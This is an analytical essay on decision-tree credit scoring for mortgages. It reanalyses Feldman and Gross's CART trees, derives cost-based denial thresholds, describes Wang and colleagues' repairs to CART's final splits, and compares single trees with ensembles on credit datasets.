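This probably explains why the loan term disappeared. Tree 2 had two good leaves among borrowers without college, and their default shares were presumably between 40% and 50%. The lower threshold turns both leaves bad, so every path for these borrowers ends in a refusal, and pruning removes all five questions, including the one about loan term. The opposite seems to have happened among college-educated borrowers. If managers defaulted at a rate between 40% and 50%, a question about rank would not change anyone's rating at equal costs, but it would at 1.5 to 1.

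On this reading, the loan term dropped out of the tree because a stricter lender would refuse everyone in that branch anyway. It may still predict default within the branch. The published conclusion that only borrower features matter when missed defaults cost more also rests mainly on tree 3. Tree 5 used the same costs and kept a question about the monthly payment as a share of income, which the study lists as a mortgage feature. Feldman and Gross discounted tree 5 because they had tested it on a single random sample instead of by cross-validation.

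### How weak the separation is

The table gives the results for all five trees. The last column is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which equals the share of borrowers rated correctly when half of them default.

| Tree | Leaves | Cost of a missed default | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 1 | .587 | .662 | 62% |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | .619 | .577 | 60% |
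| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | .840 | .334 | 59% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | .446 | .717 | 58% |
| 5 | 6 | 1.5 | .890 | .234 | 56% |

With about 3,000 loans, a useless tree would rarely exceed 52% accuracy by luck, so the trees do have some predictive power. But tree 2 misses 38% of the defaulters and flags 42% of the good borrowers. The Dutch bank's tree got 73.6% right on a similarly rebalanced sample, though of personal loans.

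Tree 3's sensitivity of .840 is less impressive than it looks because its specificity is only .334. It catches 84% of defaulters but refuses two thirds of good borrowers, while refusing two thirds of all applicants at random would catch two thirds of defaulters. Tree 5 adds nothing beyond random refusals. If a lender used tree 3 and then refused, at random, three in ten of the applicants it passed, sensitivity would be about .888 and specificity .234, almost exactly the figures for tree 5.

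Tree 1 has the best average, but it could not be used as a lending rule because it uses the loan balance *including late fees and penalties*. A bank cannot know this balance when someone applies, and the balance partly records the default the tree is supposed to predict. Tree 4 has a milder version of the same problem because it uses the property's present value. Feldman and Gross recommended trees 2 and 3, whose questions an applicant can answer when applying.

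### From a balanced sample to real applicants

The sample is half defaulters by design, but Feldman and Gross put the share among the bank's customers at under 10%. They also wrote that the roughly 1,500 delinquent loans came from several dozen thousand files. If there were 37,500 files, the share would be 4%.

If the default rate was 4%, 400 out of 10,000 applicants would default and 9,600 would repay. Tree 2's sensitivity and specificity would stay the same, because each is measured within only one of these groups. A lender following the tree would refuse 61.9% of the defaulters, or 248 people, and 42.3% of the good borrowers, or 4,061 people. That is 43% of all applicants, and 94% of those refused would have repaid.

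The true rate is uncertain, so the table repeats the calculation for lower and higher values.

| Tree | Assumed default rate | Applicants refused | Refused who would repay | Default rate among refused | Default rate among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 43% | 97% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 4% | 43% | 94% | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 10% | 44% | 86% | 14.0% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 2% | 67% | 97% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
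| 3 | 4% | 67% | 95% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 10% | 68% | 88% | 12.3% | 5.1% |

Under every assumption, the people tree 2 refuses default only about twice as often as those it passes. The share refused hardly changes between assumptions, because it depends almost entirely on how many good borrowers the tree refuses.

Later Israeli arrears rates depend heavily on how late loans are counted. *Estimating Environmentally Adjusted Risks of Mortgage Arrears for Different Socioeconomic Groups* (Borochov and Portnov, 2021) followed 88,654 loans that one leading bank made in 2010 and 2011. By the end of 2016, 11.3% had been at least three months in arrears at some point. The Jerusalem Post gives a rate of about 0.67% for Israeli mortgages more than 90 days late in 2025, but that rate counts only debts that are late at one moment. The 1990s study counted anyone who had ever been late, so its true rate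 should be more comparable to the 11.3% figure, although its follow-up was shorter.

The correction for a single leaf uses odds, meaning defaulters divided by good borrowers:

true odds in the leaf = sample odds in the leaf × (true odds overall ÷ sample odds overall)

The overall odds of default are 1 in the sample, but at a true default rate of 4% they are 4/96, or 1/24. Each leaf's odds must therefore be divided by 24. If 60% of the sampled borrowers in a leaf defaulted, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.0625, which is a default rate of 5.9%. A leaf would need 73% defaulters in the sample to reach a true rate of 10%, and the bad leaves in tree 2 average about 59%.

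Feldman and Gross wrote that they had used CART's weighting facility because their equal numbers of defaulters and non-defaulters did not match the population. But their published cost figures can be reproduced only if each class counts for half. Tree 2 missed .381 of defaulters and rejected .423 of good borrowers, which averages .402. Adding their penalty of .004 for each of its seven leaves gives .430, the published figure. The same calculation reproduces the figures for trees 3, 4 and 5. The figure for tree 1 is off by exactly .020, probably because of a misprint. If the weights had reflected a default rate under 10% and treated both kinds of error as equally costly, tree 2 could hardly have rated more than half the sample as bad.

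By the same arithmetic, tree 3 has the lowest total cost in the table only because it has fewer leaves. Without the penalty for leaves, its error rate is slightly higher than tree 2's, 41.3% against 40.2%, when both kinds of mistake count equally.

### Why would managers be a bad risk?

Feldman and Gross were surprised that college-educated managers were bad risks while their subordinates were good ones. They suggested "ruthless" default as an explanation, in which a borrower who could pay decides not to because the loan is no longer worth paying, and argued that managers lose less reputation by defaulting. They added that borrowers might sometimes default instead of repaying early, since the bank could charge a fee that cancelled any gain from refinancing.

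There is little evidence for this, as the study has no information on why anyone stopped paying. Ruthless default is tempting when the debt exceeds the value of the home and the lender can take only the home. These borrowers had low loan-to-value ratios and remained personally liable. A manager who stopped paying would also have left the debt to the guarantors who had vouched for them, so ruthless default seems unlikely.

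Research on other households also suggests that strategic defaults are a minority. Bandyopadhyay (2026) cites two estimates in *Disentangling Liquidity-Constrained from Strategic Default*, a study of American commercial mortgages. Ganong and Noel found that negative equity alone explained about 6% of defaults by homeowners who owed more than their homes were worth. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales estimated from surveys that about 26% of defaults were strategic. Bandyopadhyay expects more strategic default from commercial borrowers, because no single person in a firm bears the blame for a missed payment, as a manager would with their own mortgage.

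The balanced sample may have exaggerated the puzzle. At 1.5 to 1, a leaf counted as bad once 40% of its sampled borrowers had defaulted, which corresponds to a true default rate of 2.7% if the bank's overall rate was 4%. The 221 managers could therefore have defaulted less often than the bank's average customer and still counted as bad risks. That leaves only the question of why they did worse than other college-educated borrowers. Perhaps the bank approved managers more readily or lent them more. The difference could also be chance, since CART found this leaf by searching through 33 features.

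### Could a bank have used the rules?

Feldman and Gross called the two sets of rules "clearly attractive for direct application in a bank or lending institution setting". They expected few lenders to choose tree 3, because it used so little information, and thought tree 2 was far more likely to be chosen. They also warned that a tree might be "politically incorrect" and so hard to implement, but thought that acceptable trees with similar properties probably existed.

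Under the study's own cost ratio, which counts a default as 1.5 times as costly as a false denial, approving everyone is cheaper than using either tree. At a 4% default rate, approving all 10,000 applicants produces 400 defaults, which cost 600 units. Tree 2 still approves 152 defaulters and rejects 4,061 good borrowers, for a total of about 4,290 units. Tree 3 costs about 6,490. Tree 2 beats approving everyone only if a default costs more than 16 times as much as a false denial. Tree 3 catches 88 more defaulters than tree 2 but rejects 2,333 more good borrowers, so it beats tree 2 only if the ratio is above 26 to 1. A lender that loses money on foreclosures might accept such ratios. This bank foreclosed on nobody and recovered what it was owed from guarantors, so a late payer probably cost it much less.

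Everyone in the data had already passed the bank's checks, so tree 2 would turn away about 43% of the people the bank had been willing to lend to, on top of the applicants the bank had already refused. Citing the mortgage advisory network Darcenu, Ynetnews' *Mortgage rejections in Israel jump from 5% to 8%* reports that Israeli banks reject 8% of mortgage applications, even after a recent rise.

The rules would also have worked poorly on later borrowers. About a third of the 1990s sample had some college. Among the 2010–2011 borrowers whom Borochov and Portnov studied, 56.5% had an academic education and another 32.2% had an "associate" education. If both groups count as "some college", tree 2 would have approved nearly nine in ten of these borrowers at the first question, although 11.3% of all the borrowers fell into arrears.

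Borochov and Portnov's results support part of the tree. In their main model, borrowers with an academic education had a 38% lower risk of arrears at any given time than those with only elementary schooling, other things being equal. Education dropped out of a second version that used stepwise selection to choose the variables, so the effect may not be robust. Each extra family member raised the risk by about 2%, which agrees with the direction of tree 2's question about children but is far too small to justify a refusal. Older borrowers were very slightly riskier, the opposite of what tree 2's age question assumes. This doesn't refute the question, which applies only to borrowers without college and with small families, but it doesn't support it either. Each additional percentage point of loan-to-value ratio, the feature missing from the 1990s list, raised the risk by about 0.5%, or roughly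 10% for a loan 20 points higher.

A bank would have further reasons to hesitate before using tree 2 today. Feldman and Gross cautioned that a slight change in the data can produce a quite different tree, and US law restricts how lenders may use information about an applicant's age or children.

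## At what default rate should a group be refused?

Feldman and Gross's second tree was cheaper than approving everyone only if a default cost the bank more than 16 times as much as a false denial. The same two costs determine the default rate above which the lender should refuse everyone in a leaf.

Suppose a loan that repays earns the lender G, after the costs of funding and servicing it, and a loan that defaults loses L. In a group where a share p defaults, the average result per loan is

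(1 − p) × G − p × L = G − p × (G + L)

The lender's expected profit per loan is negative when the default rate p is above G/(G + L), where G is the gain on a repaid loan and L is the loss on a default, so this is the denial threshold. With G = $7,000 and L = $93,000 (invented, like the other dollar amounts in this section), the threshold is 7,000/100,000, or 7%. A group with a 4% default rate earns the lender $3,000 per loan on average, and a group with a 12% rate loses it $5,000 per loan. The lender should refuse the second group even though 88% of its members would repay.

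The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to G, which is about 13 to 1 here. The ten-to-one cost ratio in the earlier pruning example implies a threshold of 1/11, or about 9%.

Elkan (2001) argued in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that the costs must also be measured from a common baseline. One German credit dataset assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a defaulter, 1 to refusing a good customer, and 0 to lending to a good customer or refusing a defaulter. But refusing an applicant has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not that person would have repaid, so in his view both refusals must have the same cost.

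The mistake doesn't affect the threshold, which is 1/6 whether the bank counts a refused good customer as a loss of 1 or an approved one as a gain of 1. It does distort comparisons of totals for different sets of applicants. In Elkan's example, one bank approves one good and one bad customer and refuses one of each, which leaves it 4 units worse off. Another bank approves four customers who all repay, which leaves it 4 units better off. The difference between the banks is 8 units, but using the penalties gives 6.

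### What moves the threshold

| Situation | G | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $7,000 | $93,000 | 7.0% |
| Higher interest adds $3,000 of profit | $10,000 | $93,000 | 9.7% |
| A larger down payment reduces the loss by $50,000 | $7,000 | $43,000 | 14.0% |
| Mortgage insurance pays $60,000 of the loss | $7,000 | $33,000 | 17.5% |
| Guarantors cover all but $10,500 | $7,000 | $10,500 | 40.0% |

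A lender can charge a group more instead of refusing it. With an 8.5% default rate, the lender loses money on the group at G = $7,000 but breaks even at about $8,640. This has limits, because a higher interest rate also raises the monthly payment and probably the risk of default.

According to *Bounds for rating override rates* (2012), the interest on a loan, after funding costs, should at least cover the expected loss, which is the principal times the share lost in a default times the probability of default. If a lender charges everyone the price that just breaks even on the average borrower, it loses money on every group with above-average risk, so the refusal threshold equals the average default rate.

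The threshold also falls if the lender has limited money and can lend it to someone else. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) assumes that the lender gives a refused applicant's money to another customer, who defaults at the average rate. If that rate is 3%, the replacement loan earns $4,000 on average, so the original applicant is a better choice only if their default risk is below 3%, not 7%. The framework sets the cost of refusing a defaulter at zero, although the replacement loan earns $4,000 in that case too. Elkan warned against mixing baselines in this way, and here it raises the threshold slightly, to 3.1%.

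Down payments affect both the default rate and the threshold it is compared with. In the first invented tree, borrowers in leaf A had loan-to-value ratios above 90%. They defaulted more often than those in leaf B, and each default would also cause a larger loss. If a default costs $93,000 in leaf A and $43,000 in leaf B, the thresholds are 7% and 14%, so using one threshold for the whole tree is a simplification. *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees* (2015) calculates the loss from default separately for each borrower, as the credit line times the share lost.

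Mortgage insurance raises the lender's threshold, but the insurer needs its own. If the insurer collects $4,000 in premiums on a loan that is repaid and loses $60,000 on one that defaults, it should refuse groups with default rates above 6.25%. An insured loan has to meet both thresholds, so the applicant faces the insurer's stricter one.

Most American lenders pass on much of the risk by selling their loans. *Testimony of Robert D. Broeksmit* (2026), by the head of the Mortgage Bankers Association, gives the recent shares of home lending by dollar volume as roughly 50% for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 25% for banks and 20% for Ginnie Mae, which handles federally backed loans. A lender that sells a loan earns a fee and usually bears the loss only if the buyer makes it take the loan back. The buyer or guarantor therefore sets the threshold that matters for most applicants.

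The default rate and the loss must also use the same definition of default. Many borrowers who fall 90 days behind catch up. If one in four borrowers who fell 90 days behind caused the $93,000 loss and the others caused none, the average loss per default would be $23,250 and the threshold would be 23%.

The consulting firm Milliman (2026) estimates that 2.19% of the loans Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac acquired in the second quarter of 2026 will default, which it defines as falling at least 180 days behind at some point. A 7% limit is more than three times that average, so among loans like these it would exclude only unusually risky groups.

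G and L include only the lender's gains and losses, not the borrowers'. Suppose a false denial costs the applicant $5,000 and a default costs the borrower $30,000. Including these costs raises the threshold to 12,000/135,000, or 8.9%, so in this example the lender's own threshold is too strict for society as a whole. If default cost borrowers much more, the lender's threshold would be too lenient.

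There is some evidence that American lending has become too strict. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts (2026), lenders made about 1.08 million home-purchase loans to people with credit scores of 601 to 660 in 2000, but only 293,000 in 2025. Pew says that rising credit scores cannot explain the fall, and that delinquency rates are near 25-year lows. Either a strict threshold or rising house prices would produce low delinquency, so these figures don't show how far the threshold is from the right level.

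### Why CART puts the cut in the wrong place

A lender with a 7% threshold needs to know whether each applicant's probability of default is above or below 7%. Wang and colleagues proved that CART does not choose its cut-offs for this purpose, even with unlimited data.

Suppose a lender ranks applicants from 0 (safest) to 1 (riskiest) on some feature, and default risk rises evenly from 0 to 10% along the ranking. If the lender splits the applicants once, the average default rates of the two groups differ by five percentage points wherever the cut falls. Because this gap is constant, CART's gain is largest when the groups are equal in size, so CART cuts at 0.5.

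The two groups have default rates of 2.5% and 7.5%, and the lender refuses the second. But applicants between 0.5 and 0.7, who make up a fifth of all applicants and two fifths of those refused, have risks of 5% to 7%, which are below the threshold. A cut at 0.7 gives groups with default rates of 3.5% and 8.5%, and everyone the lender refuses then has a risk above 7%.

The table shows the results for 10,000 applicants.

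| Cut | Default rates of the groups | Applicants refused | Refused with risk below 7% | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0 | 0 | $20.0 million |
| 0.5, ordinary CART | 2.5% and 7.5% | 5,000 | 2,000 | $22.5 million |
| 0.4, CART with defaults weighted | 2.0% and 7.0% | 6,000 | 3,000 | $20.0 million |
| 0.7 | 3.5% and 8.5% | 3,000 | 0 | $24.5 million |

Even the cut at 0.7 produces many false denials, because 2,745 of the 3,000 people refused would have repaid. The lender cannot use this feature to distinguish them from the 255 who would have defaulted. It could have used the feature to identify the 2,000 low-risk applicants refused under CART's cut, and refusing them loses $2 million in expected profit.

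For any smooth risk curve, CART's best cut falls where a borrower's risk is halfway between the average risks of the two groups. Here, the risk at the cut is 5%, halfway between the averages of 2.5% and 7.5%. If the risk at the cut were closer to one group's average, moving the cut to put nearby borrowers in that group would improve the split. This condition doesn't depend on the lender's threshold, so CART would make the same cut for a lender with a 3% threshold as for one with an 8% threshold. The cut is exactly right only if the threshold equals the halfway value.

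If the threshold lies between the two groups' averages but not halfway between them, moving the cut to the nearest point where risk equals the threshold always puts more people on the correct side. If the threshold lies outside that range, CART can make the opposite error. With a threshold of 8%, both groups' averages in the example are below the threshold, so the lender approves everyone, including the riskiest fifth, whose risks run from 8% to 10%.

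Giving defaults extra weight does not solve the problem. A 7% threshold means counting each default about 13 times. In this example, that moves CART's cut the wrong way, to about 0.4, because the weights magnify differences in risk among low-risk borrowers more than among high-risk ones. The riskier group's default rate is then only just above 7%, so refusing that group earns the lender almost nothing extra.

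Elkan argued that such reweighting usually has little effect on how a tree grows, although it can strongly affect pruning. He recommended learning from the original data and then applying the threshold to the estimated default rates. Here that means using the ordinary CART cut, which is better than the weighted one but still $2 million short of the best.

### Two ways to move the last cut

Wang and colleagues proposed two fixes, both of which change only the final splits. The lender grows the tree with CART and keeps the feature CART chose for each final split, but picks a new cut-off. In a full three-level tree, four of the seven splits are final. CART still chooses the higher splits and all the features without using the threshold.

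The first method, Penalized Final Split, adds a penalty to CART's measure of how mixed the groups are. It chooses the cut that minimises

impurity + λ × [share(left) × W(|rate(left) − c|) + share(right) × W(|rate(right) − c|)]

where c is the threshold, the vertical bars mean the size of the difference, and W is a function that gets larger as a group's default rate gets closer to c. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. A group just over the threshold probably contains many people below it, so the penalty pushes the cut towards groups with clearer results.

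In their experiments, Wang and colleagues used W(d) = 1 − d and λ = 0.1. With those settings, the cut in the lending example moves from 0.5 to 0.66, and the number of refused applicants with risks below 7% falls from 2,000 to 400. With λ = 0.01, the cut would move only to about 0.56.

The proof that this method improves on CART assumes that risk changes smoothly with the feature and that CART has a single best cut. It also requires W to fall more and more slowly as the distance grows, and λ to be small enough. How small depends on the true risk curve, which the lender doesn't know, so in practice the lender has to guess λ.

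The second method, Maximizing Distance Final Split, drops the impurity measure and chooses the cut that maximises

share(left) × |rate(left) − c| + share(right) × |rate(right) − c|

In the lending example, this score is 0.025 at CART's cut and reaches its maximum of 0.029 at a cut of 0.7. The score times G + L, which is $100,000 here, equals the profit on the approved group plus the loss avoided on the refused group, averaged over all applicants. The total profit from lending to every applicant is the same for every cut, so the cut with the highest score also earns the most on approved loans. If both groups are on the same side of the threshold, the lender makes the same decision about everyone and the score does not depend on the cut.

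The method finds the correct cut under three conditions:

- The feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A lender can arrange this for any continuous feature by using each borrower's rank.
- Risk crosses the threshold exactly once.
- Near the crossing, risk rises or falls steadily.

Under these conditions, the estimated cut gets closer to the correct one as the number of loans grows. A single crossing is plausible for credit scores, since risk generally falls as the score rises, but it is less certain for a borrower's age or the size of a loan.

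In Wang and colleagues' opening example, the chance of the event rises above a 75% threshold, then falls back below it. CART's cut gives groups with event rates of about 82% and 18%, and a better cut gives about 86% and 25%. The better cut still puts the people before the first crossing on the wrong side, because one cut cannot separate a middle range from both ends.

They also tested a third method, which adds a penalty of c for each refused person who would have repaid and 1 − c for each approved defaulter, then picks the cut with the lowest total. Because c is G/(G + L), the penalties are proportional to the lender's real costs. Algebraically, this rule ranks the cuts in the same order as the distance score.

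The second repair therefore minimises cost in the ordinary way, but only at the last question. An optimal-tree search applies the same costs to every question, so it should do at least as well on the training loans. The 2025 experiments did not include such a search.

### How much the repairs help

For their simulations, Wang and colleagues invented eight formulas that give the probability of an event from a set of features. Because they knew each case's true probability, they could count how many cases each tree put on the wrong side of the threshold. They combined the formulas with three thresholds (60%, 70% and 80%), four maximum depths and three minimum leaf sizes, which made 288 settings. They ran each setting 50 times with 5,000 cases.

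The first repair had a lower error rate than CART in 78% of the settings, the second in 87%, and the third method in 88%. The last two results are close, as expected from the algebra.

The improvements were small, which is unsurprising because the repairs move only the last cuts. For each formula and threshold, Wang and colleagues reported the lowest error rate across the depths and leaf sizes. The second repair's largest advantage was 1.3 percentage points, from 8.8% to 7.5%, and in two of the 24 comparisons the printed rates were the same.

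CART has the same flaw when a lender trains a small tree to imitate a larger model's estimates instead of training it directly on defaults. When the larger model was a random forest, which averages many trees, the second repair beat the CART version in 74% of the settings.

Two features of the simulations limit their use to a lender. The error rate weights all mistakes equally, while in the lending example refusing someone with a 6.9% risk costs the lender $100 in expected profit and refusing someone with a 0.5% risk costs $6,500. The simulated events also occurred in roughly half the cases, as in a rebalanced sample such as Feldman and Gross's, where a true threshold of 7% becomes about 64% if 4% of all borrowers default. Defaults are rarer in a lender's ordinary records, so each leaf may contain only a few and the best cut is harder to locate.

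In the published version of *Policy-Oriented Binary Classification*, Wang, Jiao and Wang (2026) report that the new methods mostly beat CART on two measures of error. They recommend the first and third methods when risk may cross the threshold more than once.

In the 2025 version, the researchers also used medical records of 768 Pima Indian women, 35% of whom had diabetes, to look for groups with a diabetes rate above 60%. Both CART and the second repair produced three-level trees that flagged 188 women with a glucose level above 129.5 and a body mass index above 29.95. The trees differed on two small groups:

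| Group | Flagged by | Women | With diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose 127.5 to 129.5, body mass index above 29.95 | CART only | 19 | 57.9% |
| Glucose above 166.5, body mass index 29.95 or less | Second repair only | 12 | 66.7% |

The repaired tree flags the group with the higher rate, as intended, but the evidence is weak. The rates come from 11 women out of 19 and 8 out of 12. With one more case in the first group and one fewer in the second, CART's group would be above 60% and the other below it. The cuts and the rates also came from the same records, which tends to overstate the rates in the chosen groups.

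A second example, on 517 forest fires in Portugal, shows the opposite error. The researchers looked for conditions in which more than a third of fires were large. CART divided one set of 416 fires into groups with rates of 20.8% and 31.0%, both under the limit, so it flagged neither. Moving the cut isolated 43 fires with a rate of 37.2%. In lending, this would be a risky group that CART had left inside a larger, acceptable one. Here too, two fewer large fires among the 43 would have put the group under the limit.

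Wang and colleagues did not test their methods on mortgages. A test would need loans the lender had not used to grow the tree, and it should compare profit as well as the number of people on the wrong side of the threshold. The lending example does not show how large the gain is likely to be, because its evenly rising risk curve and its threshold are both invented. With a threshold of 5%, for example, CART's cut would already have been the best.

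## How much accuracy does a small tree give up?

Wang and colleagues' changes to the last cuts lowered a tree's error rate by at most 1.3 percentage points. Replacing the tree with another kind of model can help much more. In tests on credit data, the best ensembles, which combine hundreds of trees, have scored 2.5 to 12 points higher than single trees on a 100-point scale of ranking accuracy. Some models that a person can read have also scored higher than single trees, so readability doesn't explain the whole gap.

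### Measuring accuracy when defaults are rare

When defaults are rare, a model that approves everyone has a low error rate (the share of cases it gets wrong), so credit researchers usually measure how well a model ranks borrowers by risk.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of defaulters a lender refuses against the share of good borrowers it refuses. Each point on the curve corresponds to a different denial threshold, from one that refuses nobody to one that refuses everyone. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen good borrower, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Below, a "point" of AUC means 0.01.

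The invented tree with leaves A to D had 293 defaulters and 9,707 good borrowers, which makes about 2.84 million pairs of one defaulter and one good borrower. The defaulter is in the riskier leaf in 56% of the pairs, the good borrower is in the riskier leaf in 16%, and both are in the same leaf in the other 28%. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.56 plus half of 0.28, or 0.70.

For a model that only outputs yes or no, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The ratings from Feldman and Gross's second tree would therefore have an AUC of about 0.60.

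The AUC does not depend on the size of the predicted risks. If a model doubled every predicted risk, its AUC would stay the same, but a lender with a 7% threshold would refuse many more people. The Brier score is affected by such errors. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), so lower is better.

### An early win for trees

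Galindo and Tamayo (2000), in *Credit Risk Assessment Using Statistical and Machine Learning*, built more than 9,000 models on one set of mortgage loans. With 2,000 training records, CART had the lowest average error rate, 8.31%, compared with 11.00% for neural networks, 14.95% for a method that copies the outcomes of the most similar past borrowers, and 15.13% for probit, a close relative of logistic regression. Based on how errors fell as the training sample grew, Galindo and Tamayo projected that CART would reach 7.32% with about 22,000 records.

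These error rates mean little unless we know what share of the loans defaulted. If 2.9% had defaulted, as in Elzayn and colleagues' American data, approving everyone would have made fewer errors than any of the four methods. If half had defaulted, an error rate of 8.31% would be far better than the 40% of Feldman and Gross's tree. The study is better evidence that CART beat the other three methods on those loans than that it was accurate. It came too early to test CART against its main rivals today, Breiman's random forests and Friedman's widely used version of boosting, both published in 2001.

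### Irish mortgages after the crash

Fitzpatrick and Mues (2015), in *An empirical comparison of classification algorithms for mortgage default prediction*, used Central Bank of Ireland records of 322,915 home loans in four portfolios. They took loans that were not in default in December 2010 and predicted which would fall more than 90 days behind during 2011. Between 3% and 9% did, depending on the portfolio. They trained the models on half of each portfolio, tuned them on another 20% and tested them on the remaining 30%.

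They compared four methods. The baseline was a logistic regression that could also use pairs of features. The additive model replaces each feature's single weight with a smooth curve and adds the curves up. Boosting grows small trees one after another, each fitted to the remaining errors, and sums hundreds or thousands of them. The random forest averages 1,000 trees, each grown on a different random sample. The table gives the AUC on the test loans.

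| Method | Portfolio 1 | Portfolio 2 | Portfolio 3 | Portfolio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.745 | 0.747 | 0.770 | 0.774 |
| Additive model | 0.765 | 0.762 | 0.777 | 0.782 |
| Boosted trees | 0.781 | 0.763 | 0.776 | 0.788 |
| Random forest | 0.778 | 0.753 | 0.770 | 0.781 |

Boosted trees beat logistic regression by 3.6 points in the first portfolio but 0.6 in the third. The average gain was 1.8 points, and the additive model achieved about 70% of it. In the researchers' tests, boosting was significantly better than logistic regression but not significantly better than the other two models, though a test on four portfolios can detect only large, consistent differences. The researchers also ranked the models by the H-measure, which the statistician David Hand proposed because the AUC in effect weighs the two kinds of mistake differently for different models, and got nearly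 the same order.

Fitzpatrick and Mues did not test a decision tree on its own, so their figures show only how much accuracy an ordinary scorecard gives up. They also predicted trouble on existing loans, and one of their strongest predictors was early arrears, meaning the borrower was already behind by less than one monthly payment. A lender has no such information about a new applicant, so both the accuracy and the gaps between models could differ for loan applications.

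### Single trees against ensembles

In *Predicting Mortgage Loan Defaults Using Machine Learning Techniques*, Krasovytskyi and Stavytskyy (2024) compared a single tree with other methods on 35,828 yearly observations of 18,057 Ukrainian mortgage borrowers from 2020 to 2023, with a default rate of 6%. Random forests and boosted trees did best. The single tree performed about as well as logistic regression, neural networks and two other methods.

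The inputs included actual economic growth in the year being predicted, which a bank doesn't know at the start of the year and would have to forecast. With four years of data, growth takes at most four values, so it partly identifies the year, including 2022, when Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. The ensembles may have used this information better than the single tree did.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) made a cleaner comparison in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*. They used the FICO home-equity records, which have 23 features, to predict which borrowers would fall 90 days behind within two years, as about half did. They ran each model twice, first on the original features and then on features cut into steps, such as "external risk estimate below 64".

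| Model | AUC, original features | AUC, stepped features |
|---|---|---|
| Single CART tree | 0.757 | 0.771 |
| Random forest | 0.744 | 0.757 |
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Two-layer additive model | not applicable | 0.806 |

The tree was 2.5 points behind XGBoost on the original features but ahead of the random forest, so an ensemble doesn't always beat a single tree. The best result came from the researchers' own readable additive model, which groups the features into ten small scorecards and combines their results. It beat the tree by 3.5 points on the same stepped features, a statistically significant difference. It predicted 73.8% of cases correctly, compared with 71.2% for the tree. A lender that chose the tree for its readability would have given up accuracy that another readable model could provide.

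The gap was much wider in *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025). The AUC was 0.80 for a single tree, 0.92 for boosted trees and 0.77 for logistic regression. The tree and logistic regression each caught 63% of the defaulters, but 63 of every 100 borrowers flagged by the tree had defaulted, against 22 of every 100 flagged by logistic regression. Boosting caught 80% of the defaulters, and 80 of every 100 borrowers it flagged had defaulted. Despite the large difference in correct flags between the tree and logistic regression, their AUCs differed by only about 0.03. The AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no lender would use.

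### Where flexible models help

Many comparisons test logistic regression against more flexible models and leave out single trees. They still show how much accuracy a simple weighted sum gives up on each dataset. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) summarizes a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods by Lessmann and colleagues as showing a consistent gain of 3 to 5 points for ensembles, but the gains vary widely around that average.

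Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *FINDR*, compared logistic regression with a neural network on eight public credit datasets. On Give Me Some Credit, which covers 150,000 borrowers, logistic regression scored 0.669 and the network 0.856. On 30,000 Taiwanese credit clients, the scores were 0.722 and 0.777. On the other six datasets, the network ranged from slightly worse than logistic regression to 1.7 points better. CatBoost's boosted trees typically came close to the network, so the result probably doesn't depend on the choice of flexible model.

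The 18.7-point gap on Give Me Some Credit may be due as much to a weak baseline as to a strong network. Logistic regression gives each numeric feature a single weight, so a few extreme values can distort the model. Chen and colleagues improved their logistic regression by 3 points just by dividing the features into ranges. Extreme values hardly affect a tree, so even a small one would probably close part of the gap.

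A small gap can also mean that the data contain little that predicts default. On one of the six datasets, PAKDD 2010, every model scored between 0.58 and 0.59, barely better than guessing. On the UK data, where 4% of borrowers defaulted, all three models that Medina-Olivares and colleagues fitted had a Brier score of 0.039, about the same as predicting a 4% risk for everyone.

Better data can matter more than a better algorithm. In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), XGBoost scored 0.894 and standard logistic regression scored 0.890. A logistic regression that used each customer's daily behaviour as a curve over time scored 0.900, or 0.892 with month-end figures instead. The daily version was significantly better than standard logistic regression, but its lead over XGBoost was not statistically significant.

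### Why a small tree falls behind

A tree with eight leaves can assign borrowers at most eight risk levels, so it approximates a smooth rise in risk with a few steps. With a single feature, this loses little accuracy. In the earlier lending example, where risk rose evenly from 0 to 10%, a perfect ranking has an AUC of 0.675, compared with 0.664 for four equal groups.

A small tree gives up a lot of accuracy when several features matter at once. Suppose six features are independent and equally informative. Each follows a bell curve, and defaulters average about half a standard deviation higher than good borrowers on each one. The table, again with invented figures, shows how well different models can do.

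| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Exact values of all six features | 0.80 |
| Scorecard with four steps per feature | 0.79 |
| Scorecard with one cut per feature | 0.74 |
| Eight-leaf tree, three questions per borrower | 0.68 |

A small tree loses accuracy mainly because it needs a separate leaf for every combination of answers. Its use of steps matters less, since the four-step scorecard loses almost no accuracy. A tree that asks one question about each of the six features has 64 leaves and would match the one-cut scorecard. Four steps on every feature would take 4,096 leaves, and a lender with 300 defaults can't estimate a default rate for each. The four-step scorecard needs only 18 step weights because it uses the same weights for every borrower.

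This example puts trees at a disadvantage because no feature changes the effect of another. If loan type matters only in combination with the borrower's type of income, a tree can represent that with a few leaves, but a plain scorecard misses it. The accuracy gap on real loans therefore depends on whether features more often act separately or in combination.

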